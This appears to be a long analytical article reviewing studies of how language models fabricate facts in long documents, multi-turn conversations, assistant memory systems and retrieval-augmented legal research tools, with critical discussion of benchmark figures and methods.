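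At 32K, GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate, 1.19%, and most of the other leading models were between 5% and 7%. The median for all 35 models was about 25%. These figures are shares of the probes, though Roig sometimes describes them as the share of answers that a model makes up. If one question in 20 concerned something missing from the documents, a model with a 25% fabrication rate would invent an answer to about one question in 80.

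Roig reports that the lowest fabrication rate nearly triples from 32K to 128K. That comparison covers only GLM 4.5 and rests on few answers. The published percentages are consistent with 126 probes at 32K and 180 at 128K, which would mean GLM 4.5 invented one or two answers per run at 32K and about six at 128K. Of the 26 models with results at both lengths, 19 fabricated more at 128K and seven fabricated less. The median change was an increase of 3.8 percentage points.

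At 200K, every model Roig tested fabricated on more than 10% of the probes, but only one of them, Qwen3 Next, was among the five models that had stayed below 10% at 128K. A fairer comparison uses the 11 models with results at all three lengths. Their median fabrication rate was 23% at 32K, 22% at 128K and 41% at 200K, so the sharp increase came after 128K.

### Why zero temperature did not minimise fabrication

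People often set the temperature to zero to make a model more factual. At zero, the model always writes its most probable next token, while at higher settings it sometimes writes a less probable one. Roig compared zero with three higher settings in 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. Zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 of them, and one of the higher settings did in the other 48.

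This is probably because zero temperature makes a model more consistent, including when it is wrong. Suppose a model is asked for a pet deposit that the document doesn't mention, and it gives "$500" a probability of 60% and "N/A" a probability of 40%. At zero temperature it always invents the deposit, but at a temperature of 1 it declines four times in ten. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would always decline at zero temperature. The best setting then depends on how many probes make the model more likely to invent an answer and how many make it more likely to decline.

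The result is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares zero temperature with three other settings combined. If temperature made no difference, zero would be best in about a quarter of the combinations (22 or 23). It was best in 42, so it may still be the best single choice for avoiding fabrication. Many of the differences are also small, and results can vary even at the same temperature. At zero, Qwen3 235B fabricated on 24.0% of probes on one server and 21.6% on another with the same hardware.

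Some models get stuck repeating themselves at a temperature of zero, which is a stronger reason to avoid that setting. At 200K tokens, GLM 4.7 ran on until it hit the output limit in 2.59% of replies at zero temperature, compared with 0.05% at a temperature of 1.

### Models that find facts and still invent them

The next table pairs models that found almost the same share of the facts at 32K. Each score is the best result across the temperatures tested.

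| Pair | Grounding | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% |
| | | |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 26.5% |
| | | |
| MiniMax M2 | 97.3% | 6.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% |

Caution alone cannot explain these differences. A model can lower its fabrication rate by saying "Unknown" more often, but it would then also say so about some facts that are in the documents, which would lower its grounding score. GLM 4.5 Air declined to answer nearly all the probes and still found slightly more facts than Llama 3.1 70B, so it was better at distinguishing questions the documents could answer from those they couldn't. Llama could find a rent that was in the documents, but it often gave an answer when they didn't contain one. This fits the evidence from network internals that a model's decision to answer does not depend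 on a reliable check that its lookup succeeded.

Models that find facts well tend to invent less. Across all 35 models at 32K, the correlation between grounding and fabrication is about −0.7, and it hardly changes without the seven models that found the fewest facts, so Roig understates the link by calling the two abilities "weakly correlated". But among the models that found more than 90% of the facts, fabrication rates ranged from about 1% to almost 50%, so a high grounding score is a poor guide to whether a particular model will invent facts.

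In all three pairs, the model that invented more belongs to Meta's Llama family. Llama 3.1 70B also invented more than the 8-billion-parameter version. Roig concludes that resistance to fabrication comes from training, not size. That is plausible, but the study did not examine how developers trained the models.

The fabrication rate may also include some failed lookups. Suppose a probe is about the rent paid by Marlow Holdings, which does not exist, and the model gives the rent of Harlow Holdings, which does. Roig's scoring counts this as a fabrication, even though the model matched the wrong name and gave a figure from a real lease. If such answers are common, the two abilities are less separate than the scores suggest.

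### A test with commercial models

Roig tested open-weight models available in late 2025 on English documents written from templates. He did not test closed frontier models or study errors that carry over from one turn of a conversation to the next. Roig also works for Kamiwaza AI, a company that sells AI software to businesses. An independent study with a different method is therefore useful.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested four smaller commercial models in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They inserted made-up facts about fictional characters into Balzac's novels, so that the models could not answer from their weights. They also asked about things the text did not contain. One prompt told the model to give the most logical answer it could infer from the text. A stricter prompt also told it to reply "Not mentioned" where appropriate, and ended with "Don't make it up". GPT-5-mini graded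 the answers and agreed with a human grader on 59 of 60.

The table gives each model's results at its maximum length. "Avoided inventing" is the share of questions about missing facts on which the model did not make something up.

| Model and length | Found facts, standard prompt | Avoided inventing, standard prompt | Found facts, strict prompt | Avoided inventing, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
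| Gemini-2.5-flash, 1M | 99% | 86% | 97% | 86% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini, 272K | 89% | 73% | 72% | 90% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku, 175K | 68% | 78% | 67% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, 128K | 99% | 84% | 97% | 87% |

With the standard prompt, averaged over all document lengths, ChatGPT-5-mini found 96% of the facts and Claude-4.5-haiku found 79%. But ChatGPT also invented more, avoiding invention on 74% of the questions about missing facts, compared with 83% for Claude. This supports Roig's finding that a model can be good at finding facts without being equally good at not inventing them. The rates of invention are probably too high, though, because the standard prompt asked for an answer and did not mention that the model could decline.

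At full length, the strict prompt lowered ChatGPT's score for finding facts by 17 points and raised its score for not inventing them by 17. Across all lengths, it lowered the first score by only 6 points and raised the second by 16. The prompt added no information about the novels. It made the model decline to answer more often, and at full length the model was worse at selecting which questions to decline.

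### Whether facts still get lost in the middle

Older models were poor at using facts from the middle of a long input. Li, Li and colleagues recount in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) that GPT-3.5 could lose more than 20 points of accuracy when the document with the answer was moved there. They tested newer models by placing the only document with the answer at five different positions in a set of 20.

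Accuracy still tended to be higher at the beginning and end, but in English the gap between the best and worst positions was only 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Thinking made the DeepSeek models' results more even across positions. This was a fairly easy test, because the other 19 documents were chosen at random and 20 documents are not many for a current model.

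In longer texts, the effect depends on the model. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili found almost no effect in Gemini or DeepSeek. Claude's accuracy on questions that required inference fell to nearly 50% for facts in the middle of the text and recovered towards the end. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that models do worst on facts in the middle only until the input fills about half of the context window. Beyond that, they do better the closer a fact is to the end.

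Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also tested ChatGPT-5-mini with ten facts spread through the text. It found all ten when most were near the beginning and end, and none under one arrangement that clustered them in the middle. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili calculate a probability of about one in 100,000 that chance would produce such a difference. But their calculation treats the ten answers as independent, while the model gave them all in a single reply, so one bad reply could have produced the zero.

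Researchers disagree about why position matters. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the structure of transformers makes the effect inevitable, while *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes it to the kinds of retrieval that a model's training tasks require. The nearly flat results for several current models suggest that training can overcome most or all of any built-in bias. Position cannot directly explain why a model invents an answer to a probe about a fact that isn't in the document, since that fact has no position.

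### One driver, more than one cause

Longer inputs usually make models both worse at finding facts and more likely to invent them, but the two problems may not have the same cause. If they did, for instance because a model loses track of the text and fills the gap, the two scores should get worse together. Roig's earlier study, which reports both scores at every length, includes cases where they did not.

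| Model | Grounding at 32K, 128K, 200K | Fabrication at 32K, 128K, 200K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 87%, 75%, 54% | 35%, 33%, 33% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 85%, 88%, 81% | 7%, 16%, 24% |
| GLM 4.6 | 94%, 91%, 47% | 10%, 23%, 79% |

Qwen3 4B found far fewer facts as the text grew but did not invent more. Qwen3 Coder 480B found nearly as many facts at 200K tokens as at 32K, yet its fabrication rate more than tripled. Only GLM 4.6 fits the idea that a single breakdown causes both problems, and even its fabrication rate had doubled by 128K while its grounding had barely changed.

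The earlier study had few probes, probably only 11 at 32K. The larger study found a similar pattern in fabrication, which changed little for Qwen3 4B (25%, 30% and 26%) and rose steadily for Qwen3 Coder 480B (12%, 17% and 28%). But the 480B model's grounding also fell in that study, from 93% to 82%, so its grounding and fabrication scores were less separate than the table suggests.

Length can affect a model in several ways at once. Retrieval heads have more text to search, and more of the facts lie far from the question. A longer set of documents also contains more names that resemble a missing one, which might make the missing name seem familiar enough for the model to answer. This last effect is speculative, but it could increase fabrication without making it harder to find a lease that exists, in which case improving retrieval might not reduce fabrication.

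Long inputs can cause errors even when the model can retrieve the information it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the information needed to solve a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with irrelevant text in between. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word when tested separately, but its accuracy at solving the problems was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only blank space, and even when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it.

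In one example, a model had to add 46 to x2 after 25,000 blank spaces. It correctly gave x2 as 100, then wrote that it could not work out the answer because it did not have the value of x2. The added length led the model to decline a question it had the information to answer, which is the opposite of fabrication. Blank filler affected the commercial models very differently. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks and Gemini improved on the maths problems, but Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice problems when the filler reached 30,000 tokens.

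A better test of a shared cause would keep the document length fixed and help the model only with lookup. For example, researchers could ask about a pet deposit that a lease doesn't mention, mark that lease in the text, and check whether the model still invents a figure. If it stopped, failed lookup would explain much of the invention. If it continued, the cause would have to lie in how the model decides whether to answer.

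## Invented details in long conversations and in assistants with memory

A conversation, unlike a document the model is asked about, grows with each turn, and the model writes much of it. The model's earlier answers stay in the context window with the user's messages, and its later answers draw on both.

Suppose a user mentions that her friend Anna's birthday is 9 May, and the assistant later gives the date as 2 June. The model may have missed her message or confused the date with another, even though the message was still in the context window. The assistant may have written "2 June" by mistake earlier in the conversation and then treated it as fact. Or the software may have lost the date when it cut her message, summarized it or moved it to external memory. A longer context window would keep her message available, along with any earlier mistake by the assistant.

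### Three answers in a row

HALLUHARD, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, contains 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question is whether a witness may testify about what a defendant said the night before an alleged crime. After the model answers, another language model, playing the user, reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. This happens twice, so each conversation contains three answers. In the legal, research and medical conversations, every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

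A judge program picks out individual claims and looks up their sources on the web. Older programs of this kind read only search-engine snippets, but this one can open the full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source does not exist as cited or does not support it. In one example, a model correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA but claims that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

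On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time about whether the source existed and 88% of the time about whether it supported the claim. The two annotators agreed with each other on support 92.5% of the time. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues judged 100 conversations in each of the three citation fields and at most five claims per answer. Models seldom cite sources when they write code, so for coding the judge checked all 200 conversations for invented packages, functions and installation commands.

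Without web search, average hallucination rates ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with thinking to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano. Most failures concerned what a source contained. On research questions, GPT-5.2 with thinking got the reference itself wrong in 28.1% of claims, but in 73.8% the source did not support the claim. Not all of these errors are fabrications, because the judge is instructed, for legal claims, to reject a citation if any detail, such as a page number, is wrong, and to reject a claim if the source supports only part of it.

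### Why errors rise in some fields and fall in others

The hallucination rate rose from one answer to the next in the legal, research and medical conversations, but fell in the coding conversations. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to the models' earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation and influence later answers. They say the rate fell in coding because users start with a broad request to build something and then ask about one function or one slow query, which leaves less room for invented code.

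The same narrowing could explain the rise in the other fields. The model that plays the user in legal conversations has instructions to ask something specific about precedents, cases or principles. The third question on a point of law may therefore call for a more obscure case than the first, and models often invent details about obscure things. If the model made just as many errors when asked the third question in a new conversation, its earlier answers would not be the cause. Fan and colleagues argue for their explanation but do not run this test.

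Their more direct evidence is that false references are repeated. They counted those in the first answers to research questions and checked how many reappeared in later answers.

| Model | False references in first answers | Reappeared later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 (5.4%) |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 223 | 21 (9.4%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 (20.5%) |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 152 | 19 (12.5%) |
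| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (3.9%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 (6.3%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 (3.7%) |

Across the seven models, 137 of 1,860 false references (about 7%) reappeared, so copying seems too rare to account for most of the false references in later answers. Some of the repeats may not be copies. If a model's weights make a certain wrong title probable, the model could produce it again for a related question even without seeing its earlier answer.

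### Repeating an error takes a working memory

When a model copies a false reference from its first answer into its third, its retrieval heads have found the reference in the conversation and reproduced it accurately, so the error is not a failure of memory. If the software had deleted the first answer, the model would have had nothing to copy. Better recall of the conversation would make this kind of error more common.

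When a model repeats a reference that it invented in its first answer, it lacks a reliable record of where the reference came from. In the context window, a paper that the model invented looks much like one that the user supplied. The later copies are hallucinations but not new fabrications. The user may find the reference more convincing the second time, although no new evidence supports it.

### How mistakes lead to new mistakes

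An error can also make later errors more likely even when the model doesn't repeat it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

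All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If a model gets each turn right with the same probability p, and a single mistake counts as failure, the number of turns it can complete with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p

If a model's accuracy stays at 99% per turn, its chance of a perfect run should fall to 50% after about 69 turns. For that chance to fall to 50% within 15 turns, the model's average accuracy per turn has to be about 95.5% or less. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy declined as the conversation went on.

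The decline reflects new mistakes, not old ones carried forward, because they score each turn by whether the model added the right number to its own previous total. If the total should be 50 but the model writes 60, and the next word is worth 5, then 65 counts as correct.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones they had written, and varied how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation did some harm by itself. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the researchers added more wrong answers to the history. They call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it.

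Sinha and colleagues suggest that training to predict the next token causes the effect. In ordinary text, a calculation with many mistakes is likely to continue with more, so a model whose predictions match the patterns in such text should make more mistakes too. The experiment is good evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones, but it does not test this explanation.

Recent models that think before they answer did not show the effect. This makes sense for sums, because the word list is in the context window and the model can recalculate the total. A model that cites a paper from its weights has no such list to check. In Fan and colleagues' figures, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek repeated fewer references with thinking, but GPT-5 repeated more. These counts are small, and copying a reference is different from making a new mistake, so the two studies do not really conflict. However, Sinha and colleagues'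 result is weak evidence about invented facts, because every fact in their task was available throughout.

### Finding the first error

A model could avoid building on a mistake if it noticed it when rereading the conversation. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested whether models can find the root of an error in a long record. They took logs of AI agents, which are models that plan a task, call software tools and read the results, and had language models insert an error. For instance, an agent might act on an assumption that nothing it was told supports, or call the right tool but misreport the result.

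Fourteen models had to decide whether each log contained a hallucination and, if so, at which step it began. The best detection accuracy was 72.4% on English logs and 64.6% on Chinese ones, where several models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. On logs that did contain a hallucination, the best accuracy at finding the starting step was 76.2% in English and 68.1% in Chinese. The models could also answer "uncertain", but they did so on at most 2.2% of the logs.

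These results suggest that rereading a conversation is an unreliable safeguard. They do not show how often an error spreads, because the researchers inserted the errors and measured only detection. The models were also checking other systems' logs, and may be better or worse at finding their own mistakes. *DialFork* (2026) sets a related task, in which a program must find the turn where a conversation departs from its intended procedure. In one version, the program must decide after every turn without seeing what comes next, as it would in a live conversation.

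### Five steps between a remark and its recall

An assistant's memory system is software that writes notes about a user and searches them later. Like software that summarises the early part of a long conversation, it must select what to keep before anyone asks a question that depends on it.

Suppose a user tells her assistant in March that Anna's birthday is 9 May. In April she corrects this to 19 May, and in early May she asks when the birthday is.

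| Step | What the software does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Condenses the conversation into notes | The note records only that Anna's birthday is in spring |
| Storing | Adds the note to a database | The software mistakes the note for a duplicate of one about another Anna and adds nothing |
| Updating | Changes the note after the correction | The note still gives 9 May |
| Retrieving | Searches for notes that bear on the question | The search returns the other Anna's birthday |
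| Answering | Gives the notes to the model, which writes a reply | The model has the right note but misreads it |

If each of five steps preserved a date 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 59% of dates would reach the user intact. A model that receives only a note mentioning spring can still decline to give an exact date, but the note doesn't show whether the user never gave one or the summary left it out.

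### A postcard from the wrong place

In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) examined these steps in four open-source memory systems, treating updating as part of storing. They fed each system short texts written by language models and later asked about them in new conversations, with GPT-5-mini writing the answers. A judge program compared the original detail with everything in the database and with the notes the system had retrieved, then assigned each failure to the earliest step at which the detail went missing. People checked a sample of these assignments by hand and found 98.4% of them correct.

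In one text, Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. Garg and colleagues asked whether she would write one from a distant coastal resort. The right answer is no, but the system retrieved a note that she writes these postcards "only during certain visits to places", and the model replied that she might, since she does so on some trips.

Garg and colleagues classify this as a retrieval failure because the database still contained enough information to recover the condition about her hometown. The summary also seems to have been poor, because the retrieved note had "certain visits" in place of "her hometown". The model's reply was a fair reading of that vague note rather than an invention, and nothing available to it indicated that the database held something more exact.

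The model's answers are similarly cautious in the paper's examples of poor summaries. In one, Thorne builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10, but the notes left out the number. When asked whether he would start one at 5 out of 10, the model said "probably not". These are a few chosen examples, so they do not show how often a lost condition leads to a hedged answer instead of a false one.

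Other answers were plainly wrong. A text stated that fortune cookies come from Los Angeles, but the system retrieved nothing about it and the model answered San Francisco, presumably from its weights. A model can replace a missing conversation detail in the same way. In another case, the notes correctly recorded that a terrier did his barking routine on an upstairs balcony. When told that the dog was downstairs, the model predicted that he would probably trot up and perform it, though nothing in the notes suggested that he would go upstairs to do so. Such failures to use a correct note were rare on most tasks.

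Some of the scoring is too strict. In the harder version of one task, the texts are not allowed to use phrases such as "only if" or "unless". One text says that Gideon "usually" paints tiny sailboats when he is wistful, but when the question asks whether he would paint them in that mood, the expected answer is a plain yes. A model that had read the whole text might reasonably say "probably". Some failures on this task may therefore come from the question rather than the memory system.

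### Keeping every word does not solve the problem

One remedy for poor summaries is to store each conversation word for word, which Garg and colleagues tried as a comparison. It did best on questions about conditions, where summaries tended to drop the important words. It did worst when an answer depended on several facts from separate conversations, because the search had to find every fact and nothing linked them.

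Using a more capable language model inside the memory system did not help much either, and accuracy fell on some tasks. Stronger models sometimes wrote long notes that filled the prompt with unnecessary detail. Retrieving more notes for each question helped mainly when the answer required several facts on the same subject, such as all the kinds of hat a user likes.

Retrieving more notes could also lead the model to invent details. In one task, the texts describe Yuki Tanaka, who does not eat shellfish, and the question is whether Noah Brooks does. The correct reply is that there is no information about him. All four systems usually did well on such questions. But as the number of retrieved notes grew, the model sometimes replied that it did not remember the person and then answered anyway, using someone else's habits. Garg and colleagues do not suggest that this was common.

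### When notes disappear

In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured errors at each stage over much longer conversations. They generated the lives and conversations of 20 imaginary users, with about 1,500 turns per user spread over 10 to 20 simulated years. A longer version adds unrelated questions about facts and mathematics until each user's history reaches about a million tokens. GPT-4o judged what each memory system had stored after each session. It also answered questions about the users, using the notes that each system retrieved.

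In the shorter version, the systems stored between 15% and 74% of the details they should have kept and made between 5% and 62% of the required updates correctly. Almost all the failed updates were omissions, and at most 1.2% were wrong changes. Chen and colleagues caution that this low figure is not reassuring, because a system that never stored a user's old job cannot make a mistake when replacing it. A missed update can also cause a false answer without any invention. If a user's health has gone from good to poor, a note that was never updated will still describe it as good.

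The next table compares the two versions of the test. "Wrong" covers invented and other incorrect answers, and "unanswered" covers questions the model did not answer because the memory was missing.

| System | Details stored, shorter → longer | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43% → 3% | 19% → 17% | 28% → 55% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43% → 2% | 19% → 22% | 26% → 46% |
| Memobase | 15% → 6% | 30% → 29% | 35% → 37% |
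| Supermemory | 42% → 53% | 22% → 22% | 24% → 24% |
| MemOS | 74% → 82% | 15% → 17% | 18% → 19% |

In this test, forgetting mostly led the model to leave questions unanswered rather than invent answers. Mem0 lost nearly all its memories in the longer version, but its share of wrong answers fell slightly, while its share of unanswered questions doubled. In that version, it gave about as many wrong answers as MemOS, although it had stored only 3% of the details and MemOS had stored 82%.

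Memory may still matter, because in the shorter version the systems that stored more tended to give fewer wrong answers. MemOS had the best results on most measures, but several of the researchers who built the test also developed MemOS. The answering model also received different instructions for different systems, so comparing systems is less reliable than comparing one system's results on the shorter and longer versions.

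Nearly a quarter of the questions, 828 of 3,467, were about something the user had never mentioned. A system with an empty memory can get these right by reporting that it has no such information, which helps explain how Mem0 still answered 28% of all questions correctly in the longer version. Another 769 questions contained a false statement about the user. A system with an empty memory cannot correct these statements, which may account for some of Mem0's wrong answers.

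Inaccurate notes may do more harm than missing ones. Memobase gave the most wrong answers, and in the shorter version GPT-4o scored its notes as 32% accurate, compared with about 60% for the other four systems in the table. But when the accuracy of Supermemory's notes fell from 61% to 30% in the longer version, its wrong answers did not increase. Many of its extra notes may have come from the unrelated questions. If so, a search for facts about the user would seldom have returned them.

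Later software stores far more. *MemReader* (2026) presents a note-writing model that, in its developers' own tests, stored 96.6% of the details in the shorter version and made 94.6% of the updates correctly. But MemOS still had the lowest rate of wrong answers in their comparison, so avoiding false answers depends on the search and the model that writes the reply as well as on better notes.

### False claims about what the user said

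An assistant can also invent part of the conversation and then store the invention. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the assistant tells a user that it remembers her friends Linda and Mark supporting her. The user thanks it and mentions Linda and Joseph. The memory system then records Mark as a supportive friend, even though the user never said he was. A later answer that names Mark will have a stored note to support it.

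Chen and colleagues planted 2,648 false details of this kind in the assistant's side of the conversations, none of which the user confirmed. In the shorter version, MemOS stored 55% of them as memories, Supermemory 48%, Mem0 43% and Memobase 19%. In the longer version, the share rose to 71% for MemOS and 63% for Supermemory. The systems that kept more of what the user said also kept more of what the assistant had made up. A system could avoid storing many of these details by recording who made each statement and treating the assistant's claims about the user as unconfirmed.

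The researchers wrote the false claims about the user, so these figures measure how often a system stores such claims, not how often assistants make them unprompted. HALLUHARD does not measure unprompted claims about the user either, because its judge compares answers with outside sources rather than with the user's earlier messages.

Chen and colleagues come closest to testing for invented details, with questions that ask about things the user never mentioned or contain a false statement about the user. All the systems did better on these than on most other kinds of question. That is encouraging, but a direct question gives the model an obvious reason to check its notes. When an assistant opens a reply with "I remember you mentioned" without being asked, it may be less likely to check.

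Contradictions between turns are also scarce in DiaHalu, a dataset of labelled conversations. Rathore, Aneesh and Singh (2026), in *Temporal Graph Network*, trained a program to detect six categories of dialogue in it. The program found only about 2% of the incoherent dialogues, but it had very few examples to learn from, so the result is weak evidence of how hard such errors are to detect.

There is least evidence about conversations of hundreds of turns with real people. HALLUHARD's conversations stop after three answers, and the user is a language model that asks polite follow-up questions. Chen and colleagues' conversations are long enough, but the users are imaginary. Their annotators checked 700 sessions and rated 95.7% of them as correct, which supports the answer key but doesn't show that the conversations are realistic. A real user might correct a false recollection before the assistant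 could build on it. Or she might forget what she had said months earlier, accept the assistant's version and repeat it, and the memory system would then have her own words as confirmation.

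## What happens when the model is given the facts

If models fabricated only because they failed to recall facts, giving them the right text should end fabrication. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for documents and gives them to the model before it answers, comes close to testing this. But the search can miss the right text, so an error is evidence against the recall explanation only if the model received that text.

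### From question to answer

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial tools that use RAG to answer legal questions. Such a tool typically turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for stored documents with similar embeddings. It then adds the closest matches to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer the question. If a user asks when the Supreme Court decided an obscure case, the model can take the date from the court record instead of producing one from its weights.

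One way a model's search can fail is that there is nothing to find. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, made by LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The search returned a real case with a plaintiff named William Luther, probably because the names were similar, and the tool presented it as one of the judge's notable opinions.

The search may also find the wrong text. When Lexis+ AI was asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term.

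The model may also misread the right text. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant.

Finally, what a model learned in training may override the text it is given. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI answered that the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases and cited three articles, all of which discussed the Supreme Court's reversal of the decisions behind that standard. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may follow its training data over the retrieved text when the training data contain much more support for a different rule. That could explain this answer, but the tools don't show which parts of a document the model received, and those parts may not have included the reversal.

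A model can be right to depart from the supplied text. Legal databases contain many overruled cases, and a tool that relied on every passage it found would often give outdated law. Which source should take precedence can depend on the task, as in an example from Liu and colleagues. A user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, with no real capital. If the document takes precedence, a model that answers "Freedstadt" has hallucinated, but the answer may be acceptable if the user is writing a story and the premise takes precedence.

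### The same questions with and without web search

In HALLUHARD, Fan and colleagues gave two models the same opening questions with and without web search. The table gives the hallucination rate without search, then with it, and the share of hallucinations that search removed.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Removed | GPT-5.2 with thinking | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 26% | 33.5% → 35.6% | none |
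| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 65% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 30% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 66% | 74.0% → 48.8% | 34% |
| Coding | 25.7% → 29.0% | none | 32.2% → 15.8% | 51% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 50% | 53.8% → 38.2% | 29% |

On average, search removed half of Claude's hallucinations and less than a third of GPT's. Both models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

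The two increases, for GPT on legal cases and Claude on coding, are small enough to be due to chance. With search off, changing how much reasoning GPT-5.2 did on the legal questions moved its rate between 25.7% and 33.5%, a larger difference than search made. Still, search clearly did not help in these two cases the way it did elsewhere, and Fan and colleagues do not explain why.

The research questions are the most informative, because Fan and colleagues report false references separately from claims that the cited source does not support. With search, the share of claims with false references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT. The share of unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT.

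These two kinds of failure overlap, since a claim with a false reference usually counts as unsupported too. Subtracting the false references from all hallucinations leaves the claims that cite a real source for something it does not contain. These fell from about 45% of all claims to 23% for Claude, but only from 47% to 46% for GPT. Search gave GPT real papers to cite in place of invented ones, but GPT still cited real papers for things they did not contain. GPT's improvement looks a little better when measured only on claims with a correct reference, where such failures fell from about two-thirds to a half.

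Part of this remainder is still a retrieval failure. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. The judge program could open them, so it checked claims against text the model may never have read. GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources, which are usually ordinary web pages. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the difference between the two models.

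If so, the 46% is a weaker measure of how well GPT reads than it appears. But a model that can't open a paper doesn't have to describe what's in it. GPT could have reported only what the search results contained, or said that it had not read the paper.

### Why search nearly solves short questions

Models with search do much better on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. Fan and colleagues cite accuracies of 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview and 95.1% for GPT-5 with thinking and web search. An estimated 3% of the test's questions or answers contain errors, so the second score is close to the maximum.

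The longer answers in HALLUHARD do not explain the difference by themselves, because outside coding its rates are shares of individual claims, not of whole answers. A more likely reason is that in HALLUHARD the model chooses which facts to state. For example, a question might ask how survival analysis handles incomplete observations, and each claim in the answer needs a source that supports all of it. SimpleQA instead asks for one undisputed detail, which a single web page often states.

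Where the information appears probably matters too. Titles and authors appear in many places online, including lists of search results, while the details of a method or a finding may appear only in the full text of one paper. Fan and colleagues suggest this may be why models get content wrong more often than references. It would also explain why search corrects references so well. A short list of results is enough to show that a paper exists, but a model has to read the paper to check a claim about it.

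Results on LongFact, which tests long answers on topics well documented on the web, support this explanation. Hallucination rates on the test have fallen to around 1% for GPT-5 models, even without search, so long answers are not always a problem. The difficult cases combine an obscure subject with a demand for specific, cited detail.

### Legal research tools in 2024

Companies have sold RAG as a solution to hallucination. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested these claims with 202 legal questions, which they registered publicly before testing. They ran the tests between March and May 2024, so the results describe early versions of the products.

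A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The lower half of the table gives the share of each tool's hallucinated responses that each cause contributed to. One response could have several causes.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
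|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| | | | |
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |

Lexis, Westlaw and Practical Law differed much more in how they used the documents than in how well they found them. Poor retrieval contributed to a hallucination on about 8% of all questions in Lexis, 7% in Westlaw and 6% in Practical Law. For reasoning errors, the figures were about 5%, 20% and 8%. Poor retrieval was involved in a larger share of Lexis's hallucinations than of Westlaw's because Lexis hallucinated half as often.

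Length explains some of Westlaw's errors. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis and 175 for Practical Law, and a single false statement made the whole answer count as hallucinated. The researchers also had to guess at some of the causes, because they could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which passages it gave to the model.

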